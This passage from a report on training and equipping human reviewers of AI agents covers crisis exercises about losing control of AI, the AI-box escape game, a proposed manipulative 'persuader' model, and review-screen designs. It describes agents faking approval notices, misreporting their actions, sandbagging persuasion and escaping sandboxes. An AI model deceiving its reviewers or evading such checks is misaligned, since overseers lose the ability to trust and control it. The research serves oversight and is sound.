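Organisers of AI exercises have mostly wanted to find out what a government would need in a crisis. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise that the Institute for Security and Technology ran on 8 April 2025, alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies in Washington. Participants played US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors such as China. They had to respond to ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a company that builds the most advanced AI models. The organisers then introduced signs of foreign interference and the possibility that China had developed artificial general intelligence, often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. One attendee said that nothing was in place for such crises, neither a plan nor a manual.

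IST ran another exercise on the same theme in June. The experts it worked with believed that policymakers knew little about what losing control of an AI system could involve. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) write in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that the two exercises confirmed this. IST has since claimed that the exercises also showed that existing monitoring and response lag well behind what AI models can do. The first claim is easier to accept, because a discussion can reveal that people don't know what to do. It can't measure how well monitoring works, since the organisers decide what the monitors detect.

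RAND's sessions last two hours, need no preparation and have 10 to 16 participants. Smith and colleagues describe four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", which began in spring 2025. The participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and the facilitator chaired the meeting as the National Security Advisor. In the first of two turns, a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second, set a week later, the participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through systems around the world.

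The participants thought that an attack by China would call for military preparations against it, but that a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China to contain it. The United States could hardly do both, so they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. A reviewer is in a similar position when she stops a dangerous command before anyone knows whether the agent made a mistake or meant to deceive her. Participants also asked which systems they could shut down without shutting down everything, and reviewers need to know the same about their own agents before an incident.

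In 2026, RAND Europe ran exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France with AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough.

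The officials had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how risky its model was. A reviewer may likewise lose time wondering whether a case is serious enough to refer, and much of what she knows about an agent's work comes from the agent. Reviewers' exercises should test both problems, though a cabinet's difficulties don't tell us how often reviewers would have them.

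None of these exercises trained people to review an agent's actions. Only 17 of the 50 participants in the four runs of "Robot Insurgency" were current or former government officials; the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND ran the exercise mainly to learn from their discussion, which notetakers searched for gaps in plans and capabilities. Its report gives no scores for individual decisions, so we can't tell whether anyone got better at making them.

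Other exercises have had a similar focus. The Canadian think tank CIGI held a full-day exercise with the Canadian government in spring 2025 and drew on it for *AI National Security Scenarios*. At Georgia Tech, academics spent half a day playing the roles of governments and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Exercises at AI companies

AI companies have taken part in exercises on security incidents. In *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes two that it ran with industry and international partners, and says that OpenAI joined one in June 2024. The series was meant to improve how organisations share information and work together after an incident. This is useful to a security team but doesn't teach anyone to judge an agent's request.

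There is less public information about companies' exercises for their own staff. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, companies could tick a box if they had run at least one full live emergency drill in the past 12 months. In the answers published that July, neither the Chinese company Zhipu AI nor Elon Musk's xAI ticked it. OpenAI answered in its own words and described response plans and on-call staff but no drill, though it may still have run one.

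Zhipu, now called Z.ai, later reported at least one such drill, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025). The entry doesn't identify the participants or what they practised. The company also reported that it could withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. A drill of that ability would mainly involve engineers and would do little to train a reviewer to decide whether an agent's explanation is true.

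### The AI-box experiment

A much earlier role-play came closer to the confrontation a reviewer may face. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the dangers of AI, was arguing with people who thought they could keep a powerful AI harmless by cutting it off from the world and talking to it only through text. He proposed a game, the AI-box experiment, in which one player played the AI and the other a gatekeeper who could let it out.

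The two players exchanged text messages for at least two hours. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for that time but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The player in the AI's role could try almost any argument but couldn't offer the gatekeeper real money. The release had to be voluntary, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release by accident didn't count.

Yudkowsky played the AI and persuaded his first two gatekeepers to release him. He later played three more games against people who offered to pay him thousands of dollars if he succeeded. He won one, lost two, and then stopped playing.

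Three releases in five games is a striking result, because the gatekeeper could win by typing "no" for two hours. But with only five games, the true release rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample. They were volunteers interested in the subject, and all five faced the same persuader. Yudkowsky also kept the transcripts private, so outsiders can't tell what worked or build training on it. He may have found a weakness that most people share, or an argument that appealed only to people who already cared about AI risk.

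The game also tests only whether a reviewer can resist bad requests, though she has to approve good ones too. Releasing the AI always counts as a loss for the gatekeeper, so nobody could score badly by being too stubborn. A reviewer can also usually end the conversation. Organisers could adapt the game by choosing players at random, keeping the transcripts and adding rounds in which the AI should be let out.

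### Practising against a manipulative model

A model trained to manipulate people would be a tougher opponent than most human players. *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) proposes building one and compares the idea to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it.

Under the proposal, developers train a "persuader" model inside a secure environment to convince people of statements the developers know to be true or false. A second model studies the conversations and describes the persuader's techniques in terms people can understand. The developers use these descriptions to teach reviewers and to train smaller "detector" models that flag the techniques as they appear. The persuader then has to convince people who have a detector's help, which pushes it to find new techniques. The cycle repeats until the persuader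 finds no new ones. The developers put the detectors, but not the persuader, into ordinary use.

The true statements serve the same purpose as harmless look-alikes and also let developers compare techniques. Some techniques, such as emotional appeals, may support a falsehood about as well as a truth, whereas sound deductive reasoning favours true conclusions. A detector might find a technique that deceptive models use three times as often as honest ones. If one request in 1,000 is deceptive, this evidence raises the chance of deception to only about three in 1,000. That may justify holding an action that could do lasting damage, but it is far from proof that the agent is lying.

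In the easy version of the proposal, paid online participants judge settled facts about subjects such as science and history. In the harder version, the people who actually oversee the AI judge claims like those in real work, such as an agent's explanation of why it wrote a piece of code in a certain way. Ideally, they don't know that deception has become more likely. The harder version would teach reviewers more, but it would be an unannounced drill against a skilled manipulator.

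The most obvious danger is the persuader itself, which could escape or fall into the wrong hands. Its techniques could also leak before anyone has a defence against them. The proposal relies on a secure environment to prevent this, but models have broken out of such environments since 2022, including OpenAI's long-running model.

The practice could also harm trainees. A model rewarded for whatever works on them may learn to make threats or remarks about their families. Trainees might be left frightened or go on believing something false. Organisers should get consent to deception in advance, keep personal information away from the model and have an observer who can end the session. Afterwards they should correct every false claim and check whether trainees have become so suspicious that they reject honest explanations.

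Even if an exercise harms nobody, trainees may practise against the wrong tactics. A model may use one approach in a test about history and another when it is trying to protect a server. There is also some manipulation that a detector can't find in any single message, such as when a model misleads people by never mentioning anything good about a group it is trying to undermine. A misaligned model might also hold back its best persuasion techniques, in which case good scores against it would give reviewers false confidence.

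Most employers don't need to take these risks. They can give an ordinary model a short list of tactics and facts and have it play the agent in the billing exercise. Exposing people to weakened examples of manipulation so that they can resist it later is called inoculation, and it doesn't require the most manipulative model possible. A model built to persuade is better suited to a laboratory that wants to know how much pressure its best-trained reviewers can withstand. The 2022 proposal describes the idea's benefits as uncertain and calls for experiments to measure them.

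## Does training improve reviewers' decisions?

Training can probably improve reviewers' decisions if they practise on realistic requests and learn straight away whether they were right. The evidence for short lessons on manipulation is weaker. Some may only make people more suspicious, so that they refuse more good requests as well as more bad ones.

Most of the evidence comes from people who weren't checking an agent's work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI tools for investigators who work from public sources, calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated safeguard in its field. In the one directly relevant test it cites, which had a sample of ten, expert reviewers accepted deceptive reports on cyber threats as often as authentic ones. The review also praises a design for checkpoints where analysts approve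 an agent's work, but the designers didn't evaluate whether analysts catch errors at these checkpoints.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, people checking an agent's code improved between rounds. This seems to be a training effect, but the experiment had no comparison group.

Untrained people are poor at spotting a lying AI. In *RogueAI* (2026), a game in which players question AI agents to find the deceptive one, players chose correctly in 56.6% of 415 sessions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Those who used all eight of their questions did no better than average. Training reviewers to ask more questions would therefore achieve little unless they also learned which questions could expose a lie.

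### Preparing people for a manipulative AI

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) reports a small randomised trial in a situation fairly close to that of a reviewer whose agent is trying to steer her. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot. At ten set points the chatbot used a manipulative tactic, such as flattering the user or describing one of two hotels much more warmly. Some participants had first read a briefing defining five such tactics, and others had read it and also written a manipulative message of their own.

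People with no preparation followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions 72% of the time, compared with 60% for those who read the briefing and 59% for those who also wrote a message. Each group had only 30 people, and neither difference was statistically significant after a correction for comparing several groups. A drop of 12 percentage points would be worth a few minutes of reading, but the trial was too small to establish that the drop was real.

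Participants could also flag any message they thought was manipulative. Across the whole trial, 80% flagged none of the scripted tactics. Those who had read the briefing flagged about 10% of the tactics and the unprepared group flagged 4%, a difference that could also be due to chance.

Warnings that appeared during the conversation, when software detected a tactic, did reduce how often people followed the suggestions, to 54%, but the people who saw them were no better at flagging manipulation. They may have made better choices without being able to say what was wrong, so a quiz that asks trainees to name tactics could miss a real improvement. Trainees could also get better at the quiz without making better decisions.

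Knowing that a chatbot might have an agenda seems to help people resist persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in which a chatbot argued against participants' political views. Without a warning, people moved about 8 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. A short warning that such systems can be prompted to persuade, and may present information selectively, cut that movement by roughly half. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no measurable difference. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

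The same warning might do less for a reviewer, because she already knows that an agent may argue for its requests. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a British experiment with 1,500 people. Labelling the chatbot as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive, but showing people its instructions, including one to hide its goal, did. An employer can't reveal an agent's goal to a reviewer this way if nobody gave the agent that goal.

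A longer exercise has also had some success. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a 15-minute tutorial in which people play the part of a language model. They predict words, imitate sample answers and choose between responses according to a reward, which shows them how a model learns to produce persuasive text. The 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money for no particular cause, or recommended a hotel.

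People who had done the tutorial had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than people who had watched a video on the history of AI, though the true reduction could be anywhere from about 4% to 65%. In the comparison group, 32% agreed to pay the chatbot that asked for money without a cause, and the average effect would lower that to about 22%. The tutorial also raised people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI, but those ratings didn't predict who would resist, so trainees' confidence isn't a good sign that the course worked.

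Fan and colleagues tested their participants within the same session, so the effect may have faded by the next day. The charity appeal also became less successful, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build a general resistance that doesn't distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation. Among the people who did pay, those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no charitable cause. This is only weakly encouraging, because no real money changed hands and the comparison leaves out everyone who refused to pay.

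The warning experiments also don't show whether people got better at telling misleading arguments from sound ones. General trust in AI didn't fall significantly, but every chatbot was trying to change people's minds, so a warning that made people ignore sound arguments as well as misleading ones could have given the same result.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Suppose a reviewer refuses half of the dangerous requests she sees and a tenth of the harmless ones. After a course, she refuses 70% of the dangerous ones. She may have learned to recognise danger, or she may be refusing more requests of both kinds. The invented figures below show both possibilities, where *d*′ measures how well she tells dangerous requests from harmless ones.

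| | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 50% | 10% | 1.28 |
| After, if she is only more suspicious | 70% | 22% | 1.30 |
| After, if she judges better | 70% | 10% | 1.81 |

A test made up entirely of dangerous requests would give the same improvement in both cases.

Making a reviewer more suspicious isn't always bad, but an employer could do it more cheaply than with a course by telling her to refuse whenever she is unsure.

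Researchers have long argued about whether psychological inoculation improves people's judgement or only makes them more sceptical. Most of this research concerns false news, so it is indirect evidence about reviewers of AI systems. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news without making them more sceptical of news in general. Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the analysis compared the full curves of hits against false alarms for trained and untrained people, and that the trained group did better at every level of caution.

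However, an earlier re-analysis of two popular inoculation games found that when the true and false items were comparable, players called more of both kinds false and were no better at telling them apart. Simchon and colleagues pooled far more data, so their result is a better guide to the average effect. But a particular game's effect may differ from the average, so the disagreement still matters to anyone buying a course.

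*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 7,286 people, using true and false headlines, some of which had emotionally manipulative wording. A short inoculation video helped people spot the manipulative wording but didn't help them tell true headlines from false ones. They got better at telling them apart when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy, mainly because they believed more of the true headlines.

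A reviewer could easily make the same mistake. An agent may use alarming language about a real deadline, or calmly ask to run a command that deletes the wrong branches. A reviewer trained to recognise urgency still has to work out whether the action is safe. A course might adapt the accuracy prompt by teaching reviewers to routinely ask what an action would do, setting aside the agent's explanation. Pennycook and colleagues didn't test anything like this on reviewers, but it would take little effort to include.

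Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, included a similar reminder in their training, that a persuasive technique doesn't by itself make a claim false. They catalogued the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims and taught them to people, with three practice items and feedback. In a randomised experiment, 749 adults then rated how believable they found a mix of true and false claims.

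On average, the full lesson had no significant effect on the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims. For claims on unfamiliar topics, it widened the gap by an estimated 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, although the true figure could be close to zero. For familiar topics, the estimate was 0.04. The lesson left people's belief in true claims almost unchanged.

A reviewer who has to approve code in a language she barely knows is in a similar position to someone judging an unfamiliar claim, and she may gain more from such a lesson than an expert would. The reminder also seems worth keeping. When Guo and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the lesson without the reminder, the model rated true claims as less believable, and its judgement got worse. People didn't show this decline, with or without the reminder, but they may be more prone to it after a longer course.

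Reviewers may not recall even a good lesson when they need it. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) write in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* that there is substantial evidence that inoculated people recognise manipulation when asked to look for it, but that it is less clear whether they notice it unprompted. In their own test, which used a social media feed, inoculation had limited effect. The briefed participants in the trial by Poonsiriwong and colleagues had a similar problem, flagging only about a tenth of the tactics.

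### Inoculation against AI systems

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes applying inoculation to everyday use of AI. Komissarov's course has learners decide whether to accept each AI output, check it or pass it to an expert. It also lets them be fooled. A learner might submit work with an invented citation, be embarrassed and check more carefully afterwards. Komissarov argues that a lecture can't replace this experience, because people who have fallen for a failure resist it better than people who have only heard about it.

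He describes the idea as empirically untested for AI and supports it only with informal observations of students, who tended to start out trusting and become more selective. They might have done so anyway as they gained experience.

The trial by Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a small part of the same idea. People who both read definitions and wrote a manipulative message followed the chatbot's suggestions about as often as people who only read the definitions. This is weak evidence against active practice in general, because writing one message is very different from being deceived and finding out. Komissarov's version would be easy to try in a scenario exercise whose participants have agreed to be deceived.

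His theory has a gap for reviewers because he treats a chatbot's distortions as a by-product of training it to please users, not as a strategy. Reviewers may need different preparation for an agent that changes its story after each refusal, because the weakened example they practise on may not resemble the agent's next attempt.

### Learning from feedback

Experiments on detecting AI-generated material give some of the clearest evidence that feedback improves people's judgments. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts and asked which one a human had written. One randomly chosen group learned after each answer whether it was right, while the other got no feedback until the end. The group that got immediate feedback became significantly more accurate, and their confidence came to match their accuracy better. Those without immediate feedback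 made the most mistakes when they felt most confident.

This matters because reviewers rarely learn from their ordinary work which approvals were wrong. The experiment on texts applies fairly well to sorting commands, since both involve many separate judgements with a known answer, but less well to a long argument with an agent.

There are limits to what feedback can teach. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), players tried to tell real voices from artificial ones. They got 67% right in their first five rounds, while those who had played more than 15 rounds got 71%. Accuracy stopped rising after about 20 rounds. Most players left long before the end, and those who stayed may have been better to begin with. Practice may therefore account for less than the four-point difference.

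Training people to detect lies has a similarly limited effect. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies comparing trained and untrained people. Training improved accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation, which would put the average trained person ahead of roughly 63% of untrained people. The benefit was larger for recognising lies and close to zero for recognising true statements. Lessons about what someone said worked better than lessons about body language or tone of voice, and feedback alone had only a small effect.

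The weak result for feedback seems to conflict with the experiment on AI-written texts, but feedback probably works only when there is a reliable difference to learn. Texts from a particular model have recurring features that people can pick up, whereas honest and dishonest people often look and sound alike. A reviewer may therefore learn nothing from feedback on whether an agent's tone was trustworthy. But she can learn to tell a command that deletes every matching branch from one that deletes three named branches, and the agent can't remove that difference by writing a better explanation.

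Research on phishing training gives employers reason not to rely on test messages alone. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a large US healthcare organisation. Over eight months, the employees received ten fake phishing emails. Those who clicked on a link saw a training page, unless they were in the untrained group. Later failure rates in the trained and untrained groups differed by less than two percentage points. People who had recently taken the organisation's compulsory yearly course were no less likely to fail.

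Most employees spent a minute or less on the training page, so the trial tests how people treat such pages better than it tests what a determined learner could gain from one. Employers still gain little from a page that most employees close so quickly. This result probably applies to reviewers of AI systems better than any other from computer security, because a developer who approves a planted command and then sees a lesson about it is in almost the same situation, with other work waiting and a button that closes the page.

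An employer could instead send a planted request back to the reviewer who missed it and ask her to find the dangerous part before she continues. This would at least make her repeat the decision, but it might not solve the problem.

### Practice under stress and in simulators

Some reviewers can recognise a dangerous request but give in when an agent threatens them or keeps pressing. The relevant evidence comes mainly from stress inoculation training, which has a different aim from inoculation against misinformation. Trainees learn how stress affects them, practise coping with it and then perform the task under increasing pressure. Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996) combined 37 studies with 1,837 participants in *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* and found that the training reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress.

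*Training with anxiety* (Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans, 2011) tested in a small experiment whether practising under pressure helps police officers shoot accurately under pressure. Of the 27 officers, one group practised against an opponent who fired back with soap cartridges, and the other practised without that threat. At first, return fire made both groups less accurate. After training, it no longer affected the accuracy of the group that had practised with it, even four months later. The other group still shot less accurately under fire.

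The comparison is encouraging because both groups practised, so the pressure itself seems to have caused the difference. But shooting is a physical skill, and the officers feared something much more immediate than an agent's repeated requests. Similar practice may help a reviewer who is afraid of a public attack or of her manager's reaction to a missed deadline, but it would not help a reviewer whose problem is boredom.

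Training in handling confrontations has also changed behaviour at work. The police department in Louisville, Kentucky, trained its officers in stages and in random order, so that those still waiting could serve as a comparison. In *Assessing the Impact of De-escalation Training on Police Behavior*, Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2022) found about 28% fewer uses of force after the training, with about 26% fewer injuries among civilians and 36% fewer among officers. This evidence is unusually strong because it measures behaviour on the job rather than in a classroom test. The content of the training is of little use to reviewers, though, because officers learn to calm a frightened or angry person, while a reviewer can usually pause the agent and leave the conversation.

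Medicine has the most evidence on simulators. *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook, Hatala and colleagues, 2011) combined 609 studies of 35,226 trainees. Compared with no training, simulation improved skills by about 1.1 standard deviations, behaviour with real patients by about 0.8 and outcomes for those patients by about 0.5. Two-thirds of the studies only compared the same trainees before and after the course, which tends to overstate its benefit. It is also easy for a course to do better than no training.

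Given these declining effects, a course that produces a large gain on a simulated review screen may produce about half that gain in real reviews. Simulation seems best suited to skills with a fixed procedure, such as finding the full text of a command or revoking an agent's credentials. Medical trainees have usually chosen a career that depends on the skills they are taught, whereas a developer may see reviewing as an interruption.

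Crew resource management training teaches airline crews to share information and to challenge a captain who is making a mistake. Salas, Burke and colleagues (2001) reviewed 58 studies of it in *Team Training in the Skies*. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved better in simulators and on flights, but accidents are too rare for the studies to show whether it prevented them. The training is most relevant to referrals, since a reviewer may have to tell a senior colleague that a release should wait.

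### Why some training works better

The studies differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause of success, but the more successful training tends to have people practise making the decision itself.

| Training | What trainees practised | Feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting AI-written text | The same judgement as in the test | After every answer | Better accuracy and better-judged confidence |
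| Medical simulation | A close copy of the task | Varied | Large gains in skill, smaller ones for patients |
| Shooting under fire | The task with the real source of pressure | Visible hits and misses | No loss of accuracy under pressure, even after four months |
| Briefing on chatbot manipulation | Nothing, or writing one message | None | About 12 points less compliance, possibly by chance |
| Phishing pages at work | Nothing, unless they read the page closely | Only after a click | Under two points fewer failures |

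Repetition probably matters too, but it can't make up for poor training. The hospital employees received ten test emails in eight months and improved very little. The listeners who judged artificial voices made most of their improvement within 20 rounds.

An agent is harder to prepare for than a recording or a phishing email, because it can respond to a refusal by trying something else, as the one that attacked myNetwork did. A reviewer who has memorised a list of tactics may not know what to do when the agent uses one that isn't on it. She is better off learning checks that work whatever the agent writes, such as comparing its claim with a log it can't edit. An employer should still leave some tactics out of the course and use them in the final test, to see whether the skill extends to new ones.

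*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) raises another problem with teaching people to recognise tactics. Someone who learns that an AI system is manipulating her may not know what to do about it. The obvious remedy for false news is to supply the correct facts. A reviewer needs an equally definite next step, so a course should pair each tactic with a check or a referral.

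### How long does the effect last?

Most of the experiments on AI persuasion tested people within minutes of the training, so they don't show whether training helps a reviewer who first encounters a deceptive agent months later.

Research on misinformation has followed people for longer. In five experiments described in McIntyre's summary for the University of Oxford, Maertens and colleagues found that inoculation by text or video could still work after a month, while the effect of games faded faster. Booster sessions designed to strengthen people's memory of the lesson made the effect last longer. This suggests that people lose the benefit largely because they forget what they learned, so a refresher should make reviewers recall and use the material rather than just remind them that agents can be dangerous.

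People may forget training even if they felt it helped them. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), about 90% of 520 participants felt that a video and some practice had made them better at spotting artificial faces. Five months later, 62% of those who came back remembered at least some of the training, but only 27% remembered most of it or remembered it very well. The researchers also retested their accuracy then, using both the original faces and new ones. An employer could likewise retest reviewers on both old and new cases to see whether they have kept the skill or only remember the answers.

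There isn't enough evidence to say how often reviewers of agents need refresher training. A month is a reasonable starting interval, given the results on misinformation, but the police officers kept their skill for four months, which suggests that the effects of thorough practice may last longer. An employer can then track the whole team's results on planted cases and shorten the interval if they start to fall. Reviewers who rarely meet a hostile agent will need more frequent practice at sticking to a refusal than at reading commands, which they do every day.

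### What to put in a course

Practice on realistic requests, with the correct answer given after each one, has the best support and should take up most of the time. The feedback should point to the part of the command that determines the right decision. A reviewer who wrongly refuses the deletion of three named branches needs correction as much as one who approves the deletion of everyone's branches. Results on artificial voices suggest that twenty or thirty requests might be enough for a first session, but commands vary more than voices, so later sessions should introduce new kinds of danger.

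Lessons on what to check come next in strength of evidence. Reviewers in *Looks Fine to Me* mostly failed because their checks couldn't have exposed the fault, and lie-detection training works best when it deals with the content of what people say. For example, reviewers could learn to open a script and see what it downloads before approving a request to run it. There is much less evidence for general advice to be vigilant.

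There is good evidence from other fields that practice helps people hold to a correct refusal, but little evidence that it helps reviewers of AI systems. Such practice is worth including in training for reviewers whose agents can argue with them or contact other people.

A short briefing on manipulative tactics takes little effort and seems to do little harm, so it is reasonable to spend ten minutes on one. It should remind reviewers that a persuasive request may still be a good one. The evidence doesn't justify making the briefing the whole course, and the case for a compulsory yearly lecture is even weaker.

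An employer can test the course by first training a randomly chosen half of its reviewers, then giving both halves the same planted cases a month later. If the trained half stops more of the dangerous requests but no more of the harmless ones, the other half should take the course too.

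## What should the review screen show and ask?

Even a well-trained reviewer can judge only what she sees, and much of what she sees of an agent's work comes from the agent. If the agent describes its own action, she can check whether the description makes sense but not whether it is true. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used an agent to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket, but the basket in the browser held only two.

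An agent's account of its reasons can be wrong too. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* estimated that about 10% of the time his agent was wrong about why it had done something, and said that it sounded very confident when it was wrong.

### Facts that the agent didn't write

The reviewer needs six facts from a source other than the agent: the exact action, what it would change, whether she could undo it, where it would take effect, who authorised it, and whether anyone has already refused it during the same run. Here are two invented examples of how a screen might present the agent's second request to delete old branches.

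| | Poor screen | Good screen |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | "Clean up old branches" | The full command, with the pattern that selects the branches highlighted |
| What it changes | "Removes branches nobody needs" | 43 branches: 4 are hers and 39 belong to six colleagues |
| Can she undo it? | Blank | Partly. The last backup is six days old, and 11 branches have changed since |
| Where it takes effect | Blank | The shared server |
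| Authority | "You approved this when you set the task" | Her original instruction, word for word, and a note that the log holds no approval for the shared server |
| Earlier refusals | Blank | She refused nearly the same command a minute ago. The differences are highlighted |
| Her choices | Allow, always allow, refuse | Allow once, allow for her own 4 branches only, ask for information, refuse, stop the agent |

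A reviewer with the poor screen would have to work out what the pattern matches. The good screen shows her that 39 of the branches aren't hers.

Ordinary software can supply all of this. The program that will run the command has its exact text, and a server query can list the matching branches without deleting them. Her instructions and refusals should come from a log that the agent can't edit. The agent's explanation can appear lower down, in a box that looks different. The agent that attacked myNetwork faked an automated approval notice, so the screen should prevent an agent's text from imitating the screen's own fields.

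The software also has to run exactly what the reviewer saw. A command that starts a script may be only a few words long, so the screen needs to show the script as well. If the script changes after she approves it, her approval should lapse. Otherwise an agent could get a harmless version approved and then swap in another.

Software can list the branches that a command would delete without relying on the agent, but it usually can't predict everything an unfamiliar program will do. The screen should then mark the effect as unknown, because a reviewer who sees a blank may rely on the agent's description. Six facts are also a lot to read on every prompt, so it is better to show them all only for actions that are unusual or hard to undo. For other actions, the screen can show fewer and keep the rest one click away.

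### Summaries of a finished run

A reviewer who checks an agent's work afterwards usually gets a trace, a record of the agent's steps and its reasons for them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested traces in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for a web-browsing agent. It shows the agent's plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

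In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and found the trace long and repetitive. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter summaries and asked participants whether the agent's answers were correct. The full trace was still available.

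| Summary | What it shows | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps, in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A written justification, linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of the task's requirements, and the assumptions the agent made | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The ranking is shaky because each summary came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, and the gap between 39% and 65% amounts to about six judgements. But participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows a sensible plan clearly while hiding a step that the agent carried out badly.

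The third study compared the ordinary trace with a display that showed the full trace alongside the specification, with links between the two. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 73% with the ordinary trace to 77% with the linked display, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two extra correct judgements were about right answers, which people sometimes rejected with the ordinary trace.

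When participants found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance. More worryingly, people who missed an error were more confident with the new display, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the old one.

The source of the checklist probably explains much of this. The researchers prepared it by hand and gave a requirement a green tick whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, even if the claim was false. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks added to people's confidence. The new display made the agent's account easier to read but no more accurate. A tick should therefore appear only when something other than the agent has checked the requirement, and unchecked claims should carry a label such as "reported by the agent".

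The study may understate the display's benefits, because participants could use a browser and many did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

The list of assumptions is worth keeping even though it comes from the agent. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, which affected the price. A reviewer could check every figure in the answer and still miss this assumption. An agent cleaning up branches might assume that "old" means untouched for 30 days. A deceptive agent could leave out the assumption that matters, so a short list shouldn't reassure reviewers.

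### Warnings about manipulation

A screen can also warn the reviewer when the agent seems to be manipulating her. Researchers tested two such interfaces in 2026, both on members of the public who were using a chatbot.

In AI Watchdog, the interface tested by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, an animated dog sits beside the conversation. A separate model checks each reply, and when it detects one of five tactics, the dog barks, names the suspected tactic and asks the user to reconsider. Users could dismiss these warnings without replying. The warnings cut compliance from 72% to 54% but did not make people better at flagging manipulation. The effect on compliance was clearest when the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half of the people without warnings chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those with dismissable warnings.

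Noticing a tactic didn't always help people resist it. Across the trial, people most often flagged the chatbot's claims to have human memories or sensations, but they still followed 73% of the suggestions that came with those claims.

DISARM, built by Smith and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and MIT, warns users about manipulative chatbot replies. In a trial, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on topics such as managing money, and it secretly steered them towards a harmful goal. After its third reply, people in the DISARM group saw a notice in the middle of the screen that the chatbot could be manipulative. Each manipulative reply also carried a small tag naming the type of pressure. Clicking the tag highlighted the manipulative phrase, explained the tactic and described the chatbot's hidden aim. People with DISARM moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point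 scale, compared with 15.3 for those without it.

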